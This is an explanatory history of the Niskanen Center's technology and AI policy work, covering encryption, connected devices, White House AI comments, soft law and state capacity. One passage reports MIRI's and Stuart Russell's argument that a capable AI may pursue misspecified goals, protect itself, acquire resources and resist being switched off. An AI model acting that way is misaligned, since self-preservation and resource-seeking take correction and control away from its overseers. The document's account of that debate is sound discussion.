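# The Niskanen Center's technology policy program and its work on artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2026

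## The Center's founding and its first technology work, 2014 to early 2016

The Niskanen Center is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that drafts policy proposals and promotes them directly to members of Congress, their staff and federal agencies. Jerry Taylor and Joe Coon founded it in 2014 after working at the Cato Institute, a large libertarian think tank. They called the Center libertarian, a label it later gave up. Its first papers dealt with climate change and immigration. By August 2015 it also had a technology analyst, Ryan Hagemann, who wrote about encryption and connected devices before he took up artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016.

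The Center is named after William Niskanen, an economist whom the founders knew as Cato's chairman. He had earlier been a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, chief economist at Ford, and a member and then acting chairman of President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. The Center is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, which may lobby only within limits.

The Niskanen Center's *Conspectus*, a prospectus written no earlier than August 2014, explained why the founders wanted another libertarian organization. They argued that existing groups had achieved little by publishing research, trying to shift public opinion and helping to elect friendly politicians. Their evidence came mostly from the political scientist Matt Grossmann, who had reviewed published histories of American policy since 1945. Of 509 significant domestic legislative changes, 265 had expanded government and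 20 had contracted it. Historians credited advocacy organizations with influence in about 34 percent of policy changes, compared with 20 percent for business and 11 percent for academics. To explain the advocates' influence, historians most often mentioned a particular organization that developed a proposal or worked on policymakers' behalf (22 percent). They mentioned published policy reports less often (9 percent).

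These counts show what historians thought worth mentioning, so they are fairly weak evidence about causes, but they do explain what the Center set out to do. Its staff would draft model bills, build coalitions across party lines, testify in Congress, file comments in every important agency rulemaking, and settle for second-, third- or fourth-best reforms if those improved on current policy. Much of the later technology work took the form of public comments, which are written submissions answering an agency's request for views on a question or proposed rule.

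### Taylor's break with Cato

Taylor had spent 23 years at Cato, where he directed natural resource studies and rose to vice president, according to *Jerry Taylor*, his Niskanen Center staff biography. In 2012 the brothers Charles and David Koch fought Cato's president, Ed Crane, for control of the institute. Taylor and Coon publicly sided with Crane. John Allison replaced Crane under the settlement.

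Accounts differ on why Taylor left Cato. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Niskanen Center*, begun by Issa Rice, includes two explanations: that Taylor was unhappy with the outcome of the Koch dispute, and that he had changed his mind on climate change and could not argue his new view there. Rice marked both as lacking citations.

The dates lend some support to the climate version. Taylor stayed at Cato until 2014, about two years after the dispute. He had been a prominent climate skeptic at Cato, but in March 2015, within a month of the Center's launch, he published a conservative case for a carbon tax. Drucker (2019), in *Little-known DC think tank becomes brain trust of 'Never Trumpism'*, also reported that the founders wanted to address issues Republicans ignored, including climate. But this is evidence of what Taylor wanted to do next, not of what pushed him out, and he may well have had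 both reasons.

Writers also give different founding dates, depending on which step they count. The Center's web domain dates from March 2014, and Coon joined as vice president that May. The Niskanen Center's *Conspectus* (2019), a later edition of the prospectus, puts the start of operations in January 2015. The Center launched publicly on February 26, 2015.

### Where technology fitted in

The prospectus named five issues, none of them technology: legal immigration, greenhouse gas regulation, the PATRIOT Act (the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001), relations with China, and entitlement programs such as Social Security. In its launch announcement, the Niskanen Center (2015) kept immigration, climate and entitlements, broadened the PATRIOT Act item to civil liberties, and replaced China policy with defense spending and Pentagon planning.

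The Center's technology work began with civil liberties. The founders had planned a separate blog for each policy department, and the web addresses for the defense, immigration and climate blogs date from December 2014. The address for the technology blog, panopticontra.com, dates from May 2015. (A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate.) The first technology article that Timelines Wiki lists appeared in August 2015 and covered which government agencies encrypt their data.

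Hagemann, whose title was technology and civil liberties policy analyst, wrote it. His biography in Policy Forum's *Ryan Hagemann* lists a master's degree in science and technology policy from George Mason University and an adjunct fellowship at TechFreedom, a libertarian nonprofit. He had also been a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason, where he and senior researcher Adam Thierer wrote a paper on driverless cars.

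Thierer summarized that paper in a blog post, the Technology Liberation Front's *New paper removing roadblocks to intelligent vehicles and driverless cars* (2014). Traffic crashes killed 33,561 people in the United States in 2012, largely through human error, so delaying the technology would mean more deaths. Thierer and Hagemann therefore wanted policymakers to favor "permissionless innovation", which the Mercatus Center defined as allowing experiments with new technologies by default. They saw the alternative as the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show first that a product is safe. They expected problems with safety, privacy and liability, but thought that people would adapt to the cars as they had to earlier disruptions. Governments, in their view, should deal with real problems rather than hypothetical ones. The argument is strongest if driverless cars turn out to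 be safer than human drivers, which nobody could show in 2014.

The Center turned this into a policy of regulatory restraint, under which government should not regulate a new technology until someone has demonstrated a problem that requires it. No early grant is known to have paid for the technology work. The grants listed by Timelines Wiki include support from the Linden Trust for Conservation for climate policy in early 2015 and $360,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project for immigration that October. The Hewlett Foundation gave $400,000 for general operations in March 2016 and $200,000 for energy and climate that May. Some of the money for general operations may have paid for Hagemann's work, but nothing in the list connects the two.

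### The encryption paper

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the fall of 2015 the Center and its allies were among those pressing the Obama administration to take a position on "backdoors", deliberate weaknesses that would let the government read encrypted data (Niskanen Center, 2015). That November the Center released its first substantial technology paper, *Encryption, Trust, and the Online Economy*, in which Hagemann and Hampson (2015) examined how much encryption was worth to the economy. (Joshua Hampson was later the Center's security studies fellow.) They said openly that a credible estimate would make encryption easier to defend against people who wanted to weaken it in the name of security.

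Because no data existed on encryption's own contribution, Hagemann and Hampson gathered published figures on five things that depend on encryption or might indicate how much people value it.

| Measure | Main figures |
|---|---|
| Online banking | 18 percent of US Internet users banked online in 2000, 61 percent in 2013 |
| Online retail | Sales of about $100 million in 1994, over $250 billion in 2009 |
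| Security industry | Over 80,000 information security analysts in 2014, an occupation with no official category in 2000; a global market above $100 billion in 2015 |
| Research and development | Security products' share of patent applications rose from under 3 percent in 1992 to almost 14 percent in 2002 |
| Consumer surplus (what users would pay, minus what they do pay) | $67.7 billion a year worldwide from services that rely on encryption, or $29.40 per user |

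They reasoned from these trends that encryption must be worth much more than nothing, because people would not send card numbers or bank details over an open network without protection. They also reasoned that it must be worth less than the whole of online commerce. They could not determine where in that range its value fell, but argued that even a small share of such large totals would be a great deal of money. They acknowledged that the figures did not establish causation.

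Several of the numbers in Hagemann and Hampson's paper are doubtful. They describe electronic payments between banks as growing from $1–2 trillion a day in 2001 to over $40 trillion in 2010. The second figure is the value of 84.5 billion payments, about twelve for every person on Earth, so it must be a yearly total rather than a daily one, and the comparison then shows no growth. They also credit the National Institute of Standards and Technology with valuing encryption at between $345 billion and $1.2 trillion as of 2001. The upper figure is more than a tenth of that year's US output, which is very high for a study whose data stop in the early 1980s, and they may have written billions for millions. Their estimate of consumer surplus, $29.40 per user, is uncertain because such estimates depend heavily on the method. They also cite two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology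 who valued Americans' growing leisure time online at $2,600 per user, though that figure covers far more than encrypted services.

There is a larger gap between the evidence and the recommendation. The backdoor debate was about how much security everyone would lose if the government had a way in, and none of the five measures addresses that. Hardly anyone in the debate wanted banks to do without encryption. Hagemann and Hampson also left out device encryption, which a few months later was central to the fight between Apple and the FBI over a locked iPhone.

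They concluded that officials should avoid backdoor mandates until someone had a more accurate picture of the benefits, and should stay "hands-off" toward online security products in general. Without good data, they placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted the government to intervene, and Hagemann did the same the following spring.

### Connected devices and the 1997 framework

In April 2016 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for views on the Internet of Things, meaning objects, from household appliances to factory machines, that collect and exchange data over a network. The agency set a deadline of May 23 (NTIA 2016), and Hagemann filed the Center's response that day.

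He proposed that the government reuse a policy it already had. On July 1, 1997 President Clinton had released the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which laid down five principles for the young Internet:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
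4. Governments should recognize that the Internet is unlike older media, so rules written for telephones and television may not fit it.
5. Commerce on the Internet should work on a global basis, under consistent rules.

In *Public Interest Comment*, Hagemann (2016) took the first four and replaced "the Internet" with "IoT". He left out the fifth, although elsewhere in the comment he quoted the consulting firm McKinsey on the need for privacy rules that work across borders.

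He based his case on an analogy with the Internet, which had raised the same worries about privacy and security and had flourished after the Clinton administration declined to regulate it in advance. He also cited McKinsey's estimate that connected devices could create $1.2 trillion to $3.7 trillion of value in manufacturing by 2025, gains that premature rules might prevent.

In practice this meant relying on powers that agencies already had, such as the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair and deceptive practices, which let it punish companies that broke their privacy promises. On cybersecurity, Hagemann argued that industry should write its own standards, and that government should step in only after someone had shown both that the market had failed and that government was needed to fix it. He added that several federal agencies had been hacked over the past year, so companies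 had little reason to take their advice seriously. He did want NTIA to promote strong encryption, and cited his own paper on its benefits.

He was much more concerned about government surveillance. He wanted Congress to tighten the law where intelligence agencies and police could get around its limits on collecting Americans' data. He also preferred regulation by Congress to regulation by federal agencies, and supported the DIGIT Act, a bill to set up a working group on connected devices. He thought NTIA should avoid "multistakeholder" processes, in which companies, advocates and officials negotiate common standards, unless Congress or the administration ordered one. In his view, they had too many participants and created uncertainty in markets.

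The analogy is weaker than Hagemann made it sound. The Internet's success under light regulation doesn't show how it would have fared under somewhat more. The Internet was also more regulated than he suggested. He wrote that it had needed no "structured regulatory response" on privacy, but Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998. And connected devices can do physical damage, which websites rarely can. Hagemann and Hampson had made a similar point six months earlier, when they wrote that water treatment plants and cars were now exchanging information online, raising new security concerns.

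NTIA nevertheless ended up close to Hagemann's position. Its later report on connected devices reaffirmed the 1997 framework, and the Niskanen Center applauded. The comment probably had little influence on this, since NTIA described the framework as a policy that every administration since Clinton's had maintained.

The Center soon applied the same approach to other fields. In November 2016 Hagemann (2016), in a second *Public Interest Comment*, told federal road safety regulators that state and federal regulation was now the biggest hurdle to driverless cars. Two months later Hampson (2017), in *The Future of Space Commercialization*, recommended "regulatory restraint" for private spaceflight. He put the global space economy at $323 billion in 2015, of which satellite television accounted for $95 billion and launches for only $6 billion. He wanted the government to buy launches and other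 services from private companies, and a nonprofit body to track satellites that had no national security role. His most specific proposal, which would make permissionless innovation an agency procedure, was for regulators to approve new space missions by default and for companies to be able to appeal if their missions were blocked.

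## Arguments for restraint and soft law in AI policy, 2016 to 2018

Hagemann took up AI in June 2016, in an essay about Elon Musk. A week earlier, Musk had told a technology conference that not every AI future would be benign. Musk feared that a superintelligent system might rule as a tyrant, or that a small group might use one to seize power. He had started OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to spread AI research widely enough to prevent both. In *The Decentralization, Distribution, and Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, Hagemann (2016) thought Musk had expressed his fears rationally, but that AI clearly posed no threat to civilization for the time being. He wrote that people overlooked the AI they already used because search engines and factory robots had become ordinary. He took job losses more seriously, arguing that mass displacement of workers would become more likely as machine learning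 improved, and suggested looking at the safety-net ideas of his new colleague Samuel Hammond.

He said little about the idea in his title. Spreading AI research would make it harder for a few people to monopolize the technology, but it would also give more people the chance to build a system that pursued the wrong goals, and it would not help anyone control one.

### The comment to the White House

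Later that month the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for views on AI, including its governance, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Hagemann (2016) responded on July 22, the closing date, with *A Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*. To keep the comment short, he answered only the question about social and economic effects, so he discussed catastrophe as a social issue rather than under the separate question on safety and control.

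Hagemann started from the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A risk is a danger whose probability someone can calculate, such as the chance of fire across thousands of insured houses. A danger is uncertain when nobody has a basis for that calculation. Hagemann put runaway AI under uncertainty because nobody knew whether such a system was possible, and he argued that officials should therefore not talk as if the danger were known.

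Hagemann also argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, was unlikely in the near term. In announcing the comment, the Niskanen Center said more advanced forms of AI were "many years (possibly decades)" away. Narrow AI, built for specific tasks, was already useful in search engines and phone assistants. Hagemann expected further advances to improve autism screening and give people with impaired sight or hearing new ways to see and hear.

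He thought private organizations were ahead in addressing the more distant dangers. His main example was OpenAI, which said it did not need to make money. He also cited a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control.

Hagemann accepted that AI would eliminate some low-skilled jobs, but he said the scale was hard to measure and might not amount to mass displacement. He expected higher productivity to create work elsewhere. He also proposed a larger role for government than was usual for an organization that still called itself libertarian. He wanted government to help workers who lost their jobs with unemployment insurance and retraining, and suggested in a footnote that taxes on things like traffic congestion could pay for a stronger safety net.

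He concluded by recommending that officials avoid doomsday language and that regulators hold back until the prospect of harm became "realistic enough" to justify intervention. Until then, he wanted regulators to follow the 1997 Internet framework, as he had proposed for connected devices two months earlier.

Hagemann was inconsistent about how much evidence regulators would need. In his summary he required only a realistic prospect of harm, but in his conclusion he asked for a cost-benefit analysis that balanced "real" harms against "real" benefits, which seems to mean waiting until someone has been hurt. The difference matters a great deal if a problem is sudden and irreversible, but hardly at all if it builds up slowly.

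### Whether an unmeasured risk can be dismissed

The Mercatus Center filed a similar comment on the same day, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Thierer and Castillo (2016) argued mainly from the limits of what regulators can know. Legal scholars had proposed a federal robotics commission and an agency to certify algorithms. Thierer and Castillo replied that AI had no settled definition, so rules suited to one use might accidentally block another. They cited an estimate that AI would add $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion to the economy over ten years. But they acknowledged that some AI technologies might warrant more regulatory attention if they created substantial risks to the public. This position is more careful than Hagemann's because it lets policy differ between a spam filter and a system that controls a power grid.

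MIRI disagreed with Hagemann about the danger itself. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that researchers worried that a system would pursue the goal its designers had specified when that goal differed from what they wanted, not that machines would wake up and rebel, as in the films. He quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, who explained that a system told to maximize something that depends on only some features of the world will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. A capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help it finish the job. Nobody knew when such systems would arrive, but Soares listed work that could start at once, such as designing goals that would give a system no reason to resist being switched off.

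Hagemann's jokes about *Terminator* don't rebut this argument. Soares nevertheless recommended against broad regulation, because experts were very uncertain and AI could do a lot of good. Hagemann could therefore have acknowledged the risk without changing his policy position.

The lack of a measured probability supported Hagemann's more modest point, that officials should not present a speculative danger as an established one. But he went further, calling for "dismissive skepticism" and saying it was neither rational nor responsible to weigh nightmares about costs alongside benefits that had already begun. A probability that nobody can calculate may still be large, and Knight was interested in uncertainty because businesspeople often have to act under it. Hagemann also applied the rule unevenly. He counted "much greater benefits" still to come, which nobody had measured either, and he wanted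 government to prepare for job losses whose extent he called difficult to measure.

The best defense of his position is that imagining a catastrophe shouldn't be enough to justify restrictions, because anyone can imagine one arising from any new technology. Government could then block almost everything, and patients would lose better diagnoses to a danger that might never materialize. Regulators in 2016 would also have had little idea what to require. These are good reasons not to license or ban AI research, but poor reasons not to study the danger, since studying it costs less and could turn an uncertainty into a risk that someone can estimate.

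The White House took a position close to this middle one. Its report, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), put general AI at least decades away, so Hagemann's timeline was mainstream. The report said that long-term fears should have little effect on current policy, but it recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, so rough probabilities did exist, although the report treated them as highly uncertain.

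Two organizations Hagemann relied on did not share his confidence in private efforts. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI told the White House that public funding could help researchers work on AI's values before serious problems occurred. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, warned that commercial investment could leave safety research underfunded. Hagemann had quoted the institute's view that the best course was to speed up safety research, and then recommended that government promote consumer education.

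Later developments undercut both of his assumptions. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and by 2026 the leading general-purpose models could write, program and do mathematics. Whether or not these models count as AGI, they are very different from the single-task tools he based his case for waiting on.

### Soft law

In 2018, Hagemann argued that soft law should govern new technologies while government held back from regulating them. Soft law consists of guidance, standards, best practices and codes of conduct that create expectations but that government cannot enforce directly. He developed the idea with Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston Skees, a legal fellow at Mercatus who now publishes as Jennifer Huddleston. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), the three argued that soft law was already displacing hard law, meaning statutes and formal regulations, across much of the technology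 sector. They expected this to continue "for better or worse".

Their explanation begins with what scholars call the pacing problem, which the ethicist Wendell Wallach, quoted in *DOT's Driverless Cars Guidance* (2016), defined as the gap between a technology's introduction and the creation of laws and oversight to shape its safe development. *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World* (2018), a companion essay from the Mercatus Center, gave two reasons why the shift to soft law was probably inevitable. One was the pacing problem, which was getting worse as software spread from computing into older industries such as cars. The other was that lawmaking had become less effective as old rules piled up, interest groups gained influence and Congress lacked technical expertise. Huddleston (2023) later added that the pacing problem can sometimes be a benefit, which follows easily if one expects early regulation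 to be bad.

Hagemann listed the main soft-law instruments in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, including advisory circulars, opinion letters, policy statements and voluntary standards. Regulators can also consult companies informally, let them test products under special trial rules (a "sandbox"), or hint at tougher action if companies don't change their behavior. Usually, an agency, trade association or university drafts a standard, which then goes through a multistakeholder process until the participants reach some consensus. Companies then adopt it voluntarily, or lawmakers use it as the basis for binding rules.

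Hagemann had advised NTIA to avoid most multistakeholder meetings, but two years later he considered such meetings the step that made the arrangement legitimate.

Driverless cars were the co-authors' main example. Two bills in Congress, the SELF DRIVE and AV START Acts, would have created national rules, but both had stalled by October 2018. In the absence of a law, the Department of Transportation issued guidance in numbered versions. The first, under President Obama, was fairly prescriptive. Version 3.0, issued that October, was explicitly voluntary. It extended the guidance to commercial trucks, dropped the assumption that a vehicle's driver must be human, and set out how the department might update safety standards written for ordinary cars. Recalls, lawsuits and consumer protection law would deal with cars that caused harm.

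The example also shows a weakness of soft law. Audi had announced a car that could drive itself in some conditions but withheld that function from the United States, although no federal rule prohibited it. Uncertainty about what regulators would allow deterred the company, and voluntary guidance can remove only part of that uncertainty. The department had replaced a prescriptive document with a permissive one in about two years without a vote in Congress, and a later administration could reverse the change just as easily. The safety standards would still need formal amendment, which is hard law.

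The co-authors knew soft law had drawbacks. In *All Roads Lead to Soft Law*, Hagemann (2018) listed weaker long-term legal certainty, loss of trust in institutions, and more opportunities for industry to capture its regulators. He also worried that opponents of new technology could use the same informal channels. Conservatives disliked the freedom that soft law gave agencies, while progressives thought it let companies police themselves. Huddleston warned in The Hill that soft law could turn into "soft despotism", and wanted legislatures and courts to provide a remedy when disputes arose. The problem is hard to fix because an informal hint from a regulator may leave nothing for a court to review.

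Later evidence supports the worry about accountability. Researchers checked soft law programs against more than 100 criteria and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure the program did what it promised, according to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). They still favored soft law for AI because they thought legislation would take too long, but they found that it worked better when it had credible indirect enforcement and people saw it as legitimate.

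### The comment on the national research plan

In October 2018 the National Science Foundation was collecting views on how to update the government's 2016 plan for AI research. The plan had seven strategies, including long-term investment, safety, shared datasets and a better understanding of the research workforce. Hagemann's *Request for Information Response* (2018) praised most of the plan and asked for two changes.

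He wanted an eighth strategy, under which the government would identify rules that might hinder AI research, deployment or adoption in federal agencies and private companies. He noted that the law establishing OSTP already required it to review regulations that interfered with desirable innovation. He again cited driverless cars as a warning. The Pentagon had funded competitions that advanced the technology in the 2000s, but nobody had revised the safety standards early, and developers still had to comply with them.

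Hagemann wanted government to look ahead for regulatory barriers but not for harms. This is defensible because officials can read an existing regulation and see what it forbids, whereas a future harm may never happen. But he conceded that nobody could foresee every problem from widespread use of AI, and some of the rules he wanted to remove might have prevented one.

Hagemann also objected to the 2016 plan's call for research on building justice and fairness into AI systems. He argued that this would require engineers to settle ancient philosophical disputes and would favor some people's values over others'. He asked the government instead to study ways of correcting identifiable harms after they occurred, and to compare "ethically-neutral" designs with designs that embodied fixed values. A neutral design probably does not exist. Someone who builds a system to rank loan applicants, for example,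 has to decide which mistakes matter most, which is a judgment about values.

Hagemann discussed China only briefly. He wrote that China and other countries were investing intensely in AI and that the United States had to surpass them, and he later warned against falling behind in a "global AI race". He gave no figures for Chinese spending and no evidence that American regulation had caused the country to lose its lead. The point added urgency to a deregulatory proposal he had already made on other grounds.

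### The Policymaker's Guide

The program's largest publication, *The Policymaker's Guide to Emerging Technologies* (Hagemann, Majkut and colleagues 2018), came out the following month. It covered subjects from gene therapy to supersonic flight and included a separate part on AI. The technology staff seems to have been small, since two of the four authors came from elsewhere in the Center: Joseph Majkut directed climate policy and Hammond directed poverty and welfare policy. Hagemann had become senior director for policy and Alec Stapp was technology policy fellow, the same titles they had used that July when writing to NTIA in *International Internet Policy Priorities* (Hagemann and Stapp 2018). The acknowledgments include ten past and present affiliates, among them Hampson and the neuroscientist Anastasia Greenberg.

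They based their general case for light regulation on a comparison with Europe. They called the previous 25 years a natural experiment in which the European Union had strict rules and the United States was the control group. Seven of the ten largest Internet companies were American, and none of the top twenty was European. But the groups in a natural experiment need to be otherwise alike, and the United States also had more venture capital, a single large market in one language, and an established computer industry. Any of these could explain much of the difference.

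On AI itself, the authors recommended action in three areas.

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Digital advertising | Keep industry self-regulation; weigh the economic costs of privacy rules; adopt no rules aimed specifically at AI |
| Medical devices | Issue clearer guidance on AI; keep development standards flexible; open the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) pilot program to AI developers |
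| Automated decisions | Hold operators accountable for harm; pass the AI in Government Act; give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) no new power to make rules |

The advertising section relied heavily on a 2010 McKinsey estimate that consumers received about 85 percent of the surplus value from services funded by advertising. Hagemann and colleagues inferred that people would rather have free services than more privacy. This inference is weaker the less users know about what companies collect about them.

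The medical section is the most concrete. The FDA was testing a program that would vet software developers as organizations, so that it would not have to review every product in full before sale. The Center had told the FDA in July 2018 that its criteria were too vague, and had asked for scoring sheets, minimum thresholds and a section on good practice in AI development. It had also proposed a formula for how risky a product was:

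Risk = (severity of the most serious condition + share of users who have it + error rate) ÷ 3

Each of the three terms runs from 0 to 1. The formula was meant to be more predictable than an official's judgment, and it would be. But simply averaging the terms gives strange results. A product that never errs (error rate 0) when checking for a lethal disease (severity 1) that every user has (share 1) scores 0.67. So does a product that is always wrong when checking for an equally lethal disease found in 1 percent of users. Multiplying severity by the error rate would at least have given the two products different scores.

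For automated decisions in general, Hagemann and colleagues rejected "algorithmic transparency", meaning a requirement that companies disclose a system's inner workings. They thought this was nearly impossible with neural networks and would be of little use to consumers even if it could be done. They preferred "algorithmic accountability", a principle they took from Joshua New and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation. Under this principle, whoever used a system to make decisions would be responsible for the consequences and would have to explain a particular decision in non-technical terms. A regulator would ask whether a consumer had suffered an unfair injury, such as discrimination or financial loss, before considering a penalty.

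The paper judges how likely an injury is with a scale designed for privacy, which rates the use of personal data as high in potential harm when a human is involved and low when none is. That makes sense for privacy, where the worry is often that another person will see something embarrassing. It works badly for automated decisions, because a computer's wrongful refusal of a loan would be rated low if no human was involved. The paper also leaves unclear who would make companies explain themselves. It calls on policymakers to "insist" on accountability, but it opposes new rulemaking power for the FTC and says that its procedure is not a template for legislation.

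The 2018 guide kept much of the 2016 position. It still based policy on the Clinton framework, called for proof of harm before regulation, and told officials to avoid worst-case scenarios. It added proposals for particular agencies and a theory of how informal rules could stand in for statutes. In 2016 Hagemann had written that it was unclear whether a runaway AI was possible, but in 2018 he and his co-authors wrote, without citing any support, that AI "does not pose an existential threat to civilization".

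## Staff departures and the move toward state capacity, 2019 to 2023

The technology program lost both of its leading analysts within about six months of the *Policymaker's Guide*. Stapp joined the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to regulation, in March 2019, and Hagemann joined as a senior policy fellow in May, according to their ICLE biographies. Why they left is unclear.

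Stapp went on to direct technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, then co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on subjects such as biotechnology, infrastructure and high-skilled immigration. He is its co-chief executive, according to his biography on its website. Hagemann moved to IBM, where he is a technology policy executive, according to his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization.

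It is also unclear whether anyone succeeded Hagemann, and whether the Center formally closed the program or let it lapse. In a prospectus from no later than May 2019, the Niskanen Center still listed technology regulation among its five "fully operational" departments. It supported voluntary standards for driverless cars and connected devices, and urged lawmakers not to pass new privacy laws for AI. The department no longer existed by January 2026. In *Institutional renewal. Effective government. Prosperity*, Gayer (2026) described departments for social policy, climate and energy, immigration, and criminal justice, along with a State Capacity Initiative, but none for technology.

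### From libertarianism to moderation

The Center's politics had begun to change before either man left. In October 2018 its president explained in *The Alternative to Ideology* why he no longer considered himself a libertarian (Taylor, 2018). He wrote that he had started the Center hoping to redefine libertarianism around social justice, but had since dropped that project because he had abandoned ideology altogether.

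Taylor's main example was climate policy at Cato. He argued that libertarian principles can't be used to work out how the atmosphere behaves, only to help choose a remedy if warming requires one. Some libertarians might want a carbon tax, while others might let people sue emitters for damage. Cato rejected both. In 2007 David Schoenbrod used the institute's byline on an op-ed suggesting a carbon tax, which infuriated management and led to his resignation. In 2010 Cato argued in a court brief that judges should leave climate policy to legislatures. That left adapting to a warmer world, which Taylor thought defensible only if scientists were exaggerating the danger, so his colleagues disputed the science. Psychologists call this motivated cognition, in which people decide what to believe and then reason toward it.

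The essay also supports the view that Taylor left Cato over climate change, although he wrote it four years after his departure. He wrote that his first doubts about his old ideology came from losing faith in the case against climate action, and that he could find no argument on the subject that resonated with his colleagues.

Taylor's broader objection was that nobody can show that liberty should outrank equity, community or material well-being in every policy dispute. He wanted people to weigh these values case by case, and acknowledged that this takes much more expertise than following an ideology. But he offered no method for doing so, and accepted that each person would weight principles differently, so two moderates with the same facts could still reach opposite conclusions.

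Four of his colleagues offered more of a program that December in *The center can hold* (Lindsey, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018). They argued that failures of governance had made Donald Trump's election possible, and that democratic institutions would regain public trust only by solving real problems. They thought the usual fight between a pro-market right and a pro-government left was a mistake because markets and government depend on each other. Politicians write and maintain the rules that markets run on, so "simply leaving markets alone doesn't make them work well". Giving government more power and money doesn't automatically make it work better either. They wanted to repeal regulations that protect privileged insiders, and to expand social insurance for people whom competition and new technology put out of work. Two of them later called this combination a "free-market welfare state"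 in the Niskanen Center's *A new policy synthesis*.

In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Niskanen Center still described free markets and effective government as mutually dependent. Gayer wrote that the founders were libertarians who had already grown skeptical of strict antigovernment thinking. This slightly simplifies the history, since by Taylor's account they had meant to reform libertarianism, not leave it.

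The new politics was in tension with the old technology policy but did not obviously rule it out. Hagemann had applied a general presumption of regulatory restraint to household gadgets, cars and AI alike, which is hard to reconcile with Taylor's case-by-case approach. If markets depend on rules, leaving a new technology without rules is also a policy choice that needs justification. But Taylor warned about unintended consequences and the limits of knowledge, which are among the best arguments for restraint. Hagemann had already combined light regulation with a stronger safety net in his 2016 comment on AI.

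The Center seems to have seen no conflict between its new politics and its old technology policy. It published the *Policymaker's Guide* a month after Taylor's essay and set out both positions side by side in the 2019 prospectus. It was somewhat warmer toward regulators than Hagemann had been, writing that agencies could promote "legitimacy, trust, and certainty in new technologies". Taylor's essay, the December paper and the two departures all fell within about seven months, but there is no evidence that the change in politics caused either departure.

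### Lindsey's paper on state capacity

The Niskanen Center's *Three motivations for state capacity libertarianism* criticized opponents of big government who would rather it worked badly, in the hope that frustrated voters will shrink it. Milton Friedman, for example, helped invent the withholding of income tax from wages but later wanted it abolished because it makes taxes easier to collect. The paper argued that this strategy had not worked. Declining trust in public institutions had not produced smaller government, but it did seem to have helped authoritarians.

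Brink Lindsey, a vice president of the Center and co-author of the December 2018 paper, turned this concern into a research agenda. In November 2021, his paper *State Capacity* (Lindsey 2021) announced a new Project on State Capacity. Geoff Kabaservice, in an interview for the Niskanen Center, called the paper "a manifesto of sorts" for the project.

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. Lindsey began with a narrower definition from the economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, which covers collecting taxes, enforcing law and order, and providing public goods. Scholars had developed the concept to explain why rich countries have capable governments and poor ones usually don't. The COVID-19 pandemic did not fit that pattern, because several poorer countries in East Asia contained the virus much better than the United States did. Lindsey also cited the Iraq War,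 Hurricane Katrina and the 2008 financial crisis as American failures.

He set aside the Constitution's role because, although it makes it hard for government to act, it is nearly impossible to amend. The United States had also governed itself better under the same Constitution, so he looked for causes that had arisen since the 1960s and blamed both parties.

He argued that the right's useful skepticism about government had turned into contempt. Republicans held down spending on public goods and made it politically risky to hire civil servants or pay them more. Federal spending had grown about fivefold since 1960 after inflation, but the civilian workforce, at 2.1 million, was barely larger than when Eisenhower left office. Agencies filled the gap with contractors, who cost about as much as the entire federal payroll, and too few officials remained to supervise them.

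The left had damaged state capacity unintentionally. Reformers of the 1960s and 1970s wanted government to do more but distrusted the people running it, so they gave the public new rights to comment on rules, see documents and sue. Each right gave people another way to delay or stop a decision. Lindsey drew on the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who argued that these procedures don't even prevent industry from capturing its regulators, because although anyone may take part, the organizations with the most money and expertise do so most effectively.

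Lindsey proposed work in five areas:

1. **The federal workforce.** Hire more people, loosen the rules on hiring, firing and pay, and cut the roughly 4,000 political appointments.
2. **Tax collection.** Close the gap between taxes owed and taxes paid, which the Treasury had recently put at $600 billion a year.
3. **Information technology.** Overhaul how the government buys and uses it. Among federal IT workers, those over 50 outnumbered those under 30 by 19 to 1.
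4. **Environmental review.** Reduce the delays and cost overruns it causes in building infrastructure.
5. **Public health.** Rebuild the agencies that would have to handle the next pandemic.

The paper makes a stronger case that American government has serious weaknesses than that it has declined. Lindsey called the tax gap an important measure of a country's lack of capacity, but he reported that it had hovered around 15 percent for 30 years, which is a lasting weakness rather than a decline. He cited a fall in discretionary domestic spending from about 5 percent of GDP in the late 1970s to 3 percent in 2019, but that measures spending rather than performance. The period he chose as the high point includes the Moon landings but also overlaps with the Vietnam War. The argument about procedure has more direct support, especially from construction, though he acknowledged that reviews were only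 one of several causes of rising costs there.

Hagemann had mostly asked whether government should act on a new technology, while Lindsey asked whether it could act well once it had decided to. The questions are connected because a government's incompetence is a reason for restraint. Hagemann had cited hacks of federal agencies as a reason for companies to doubt the government's security advice, but Lindsey would have treated them as a problem to fix.

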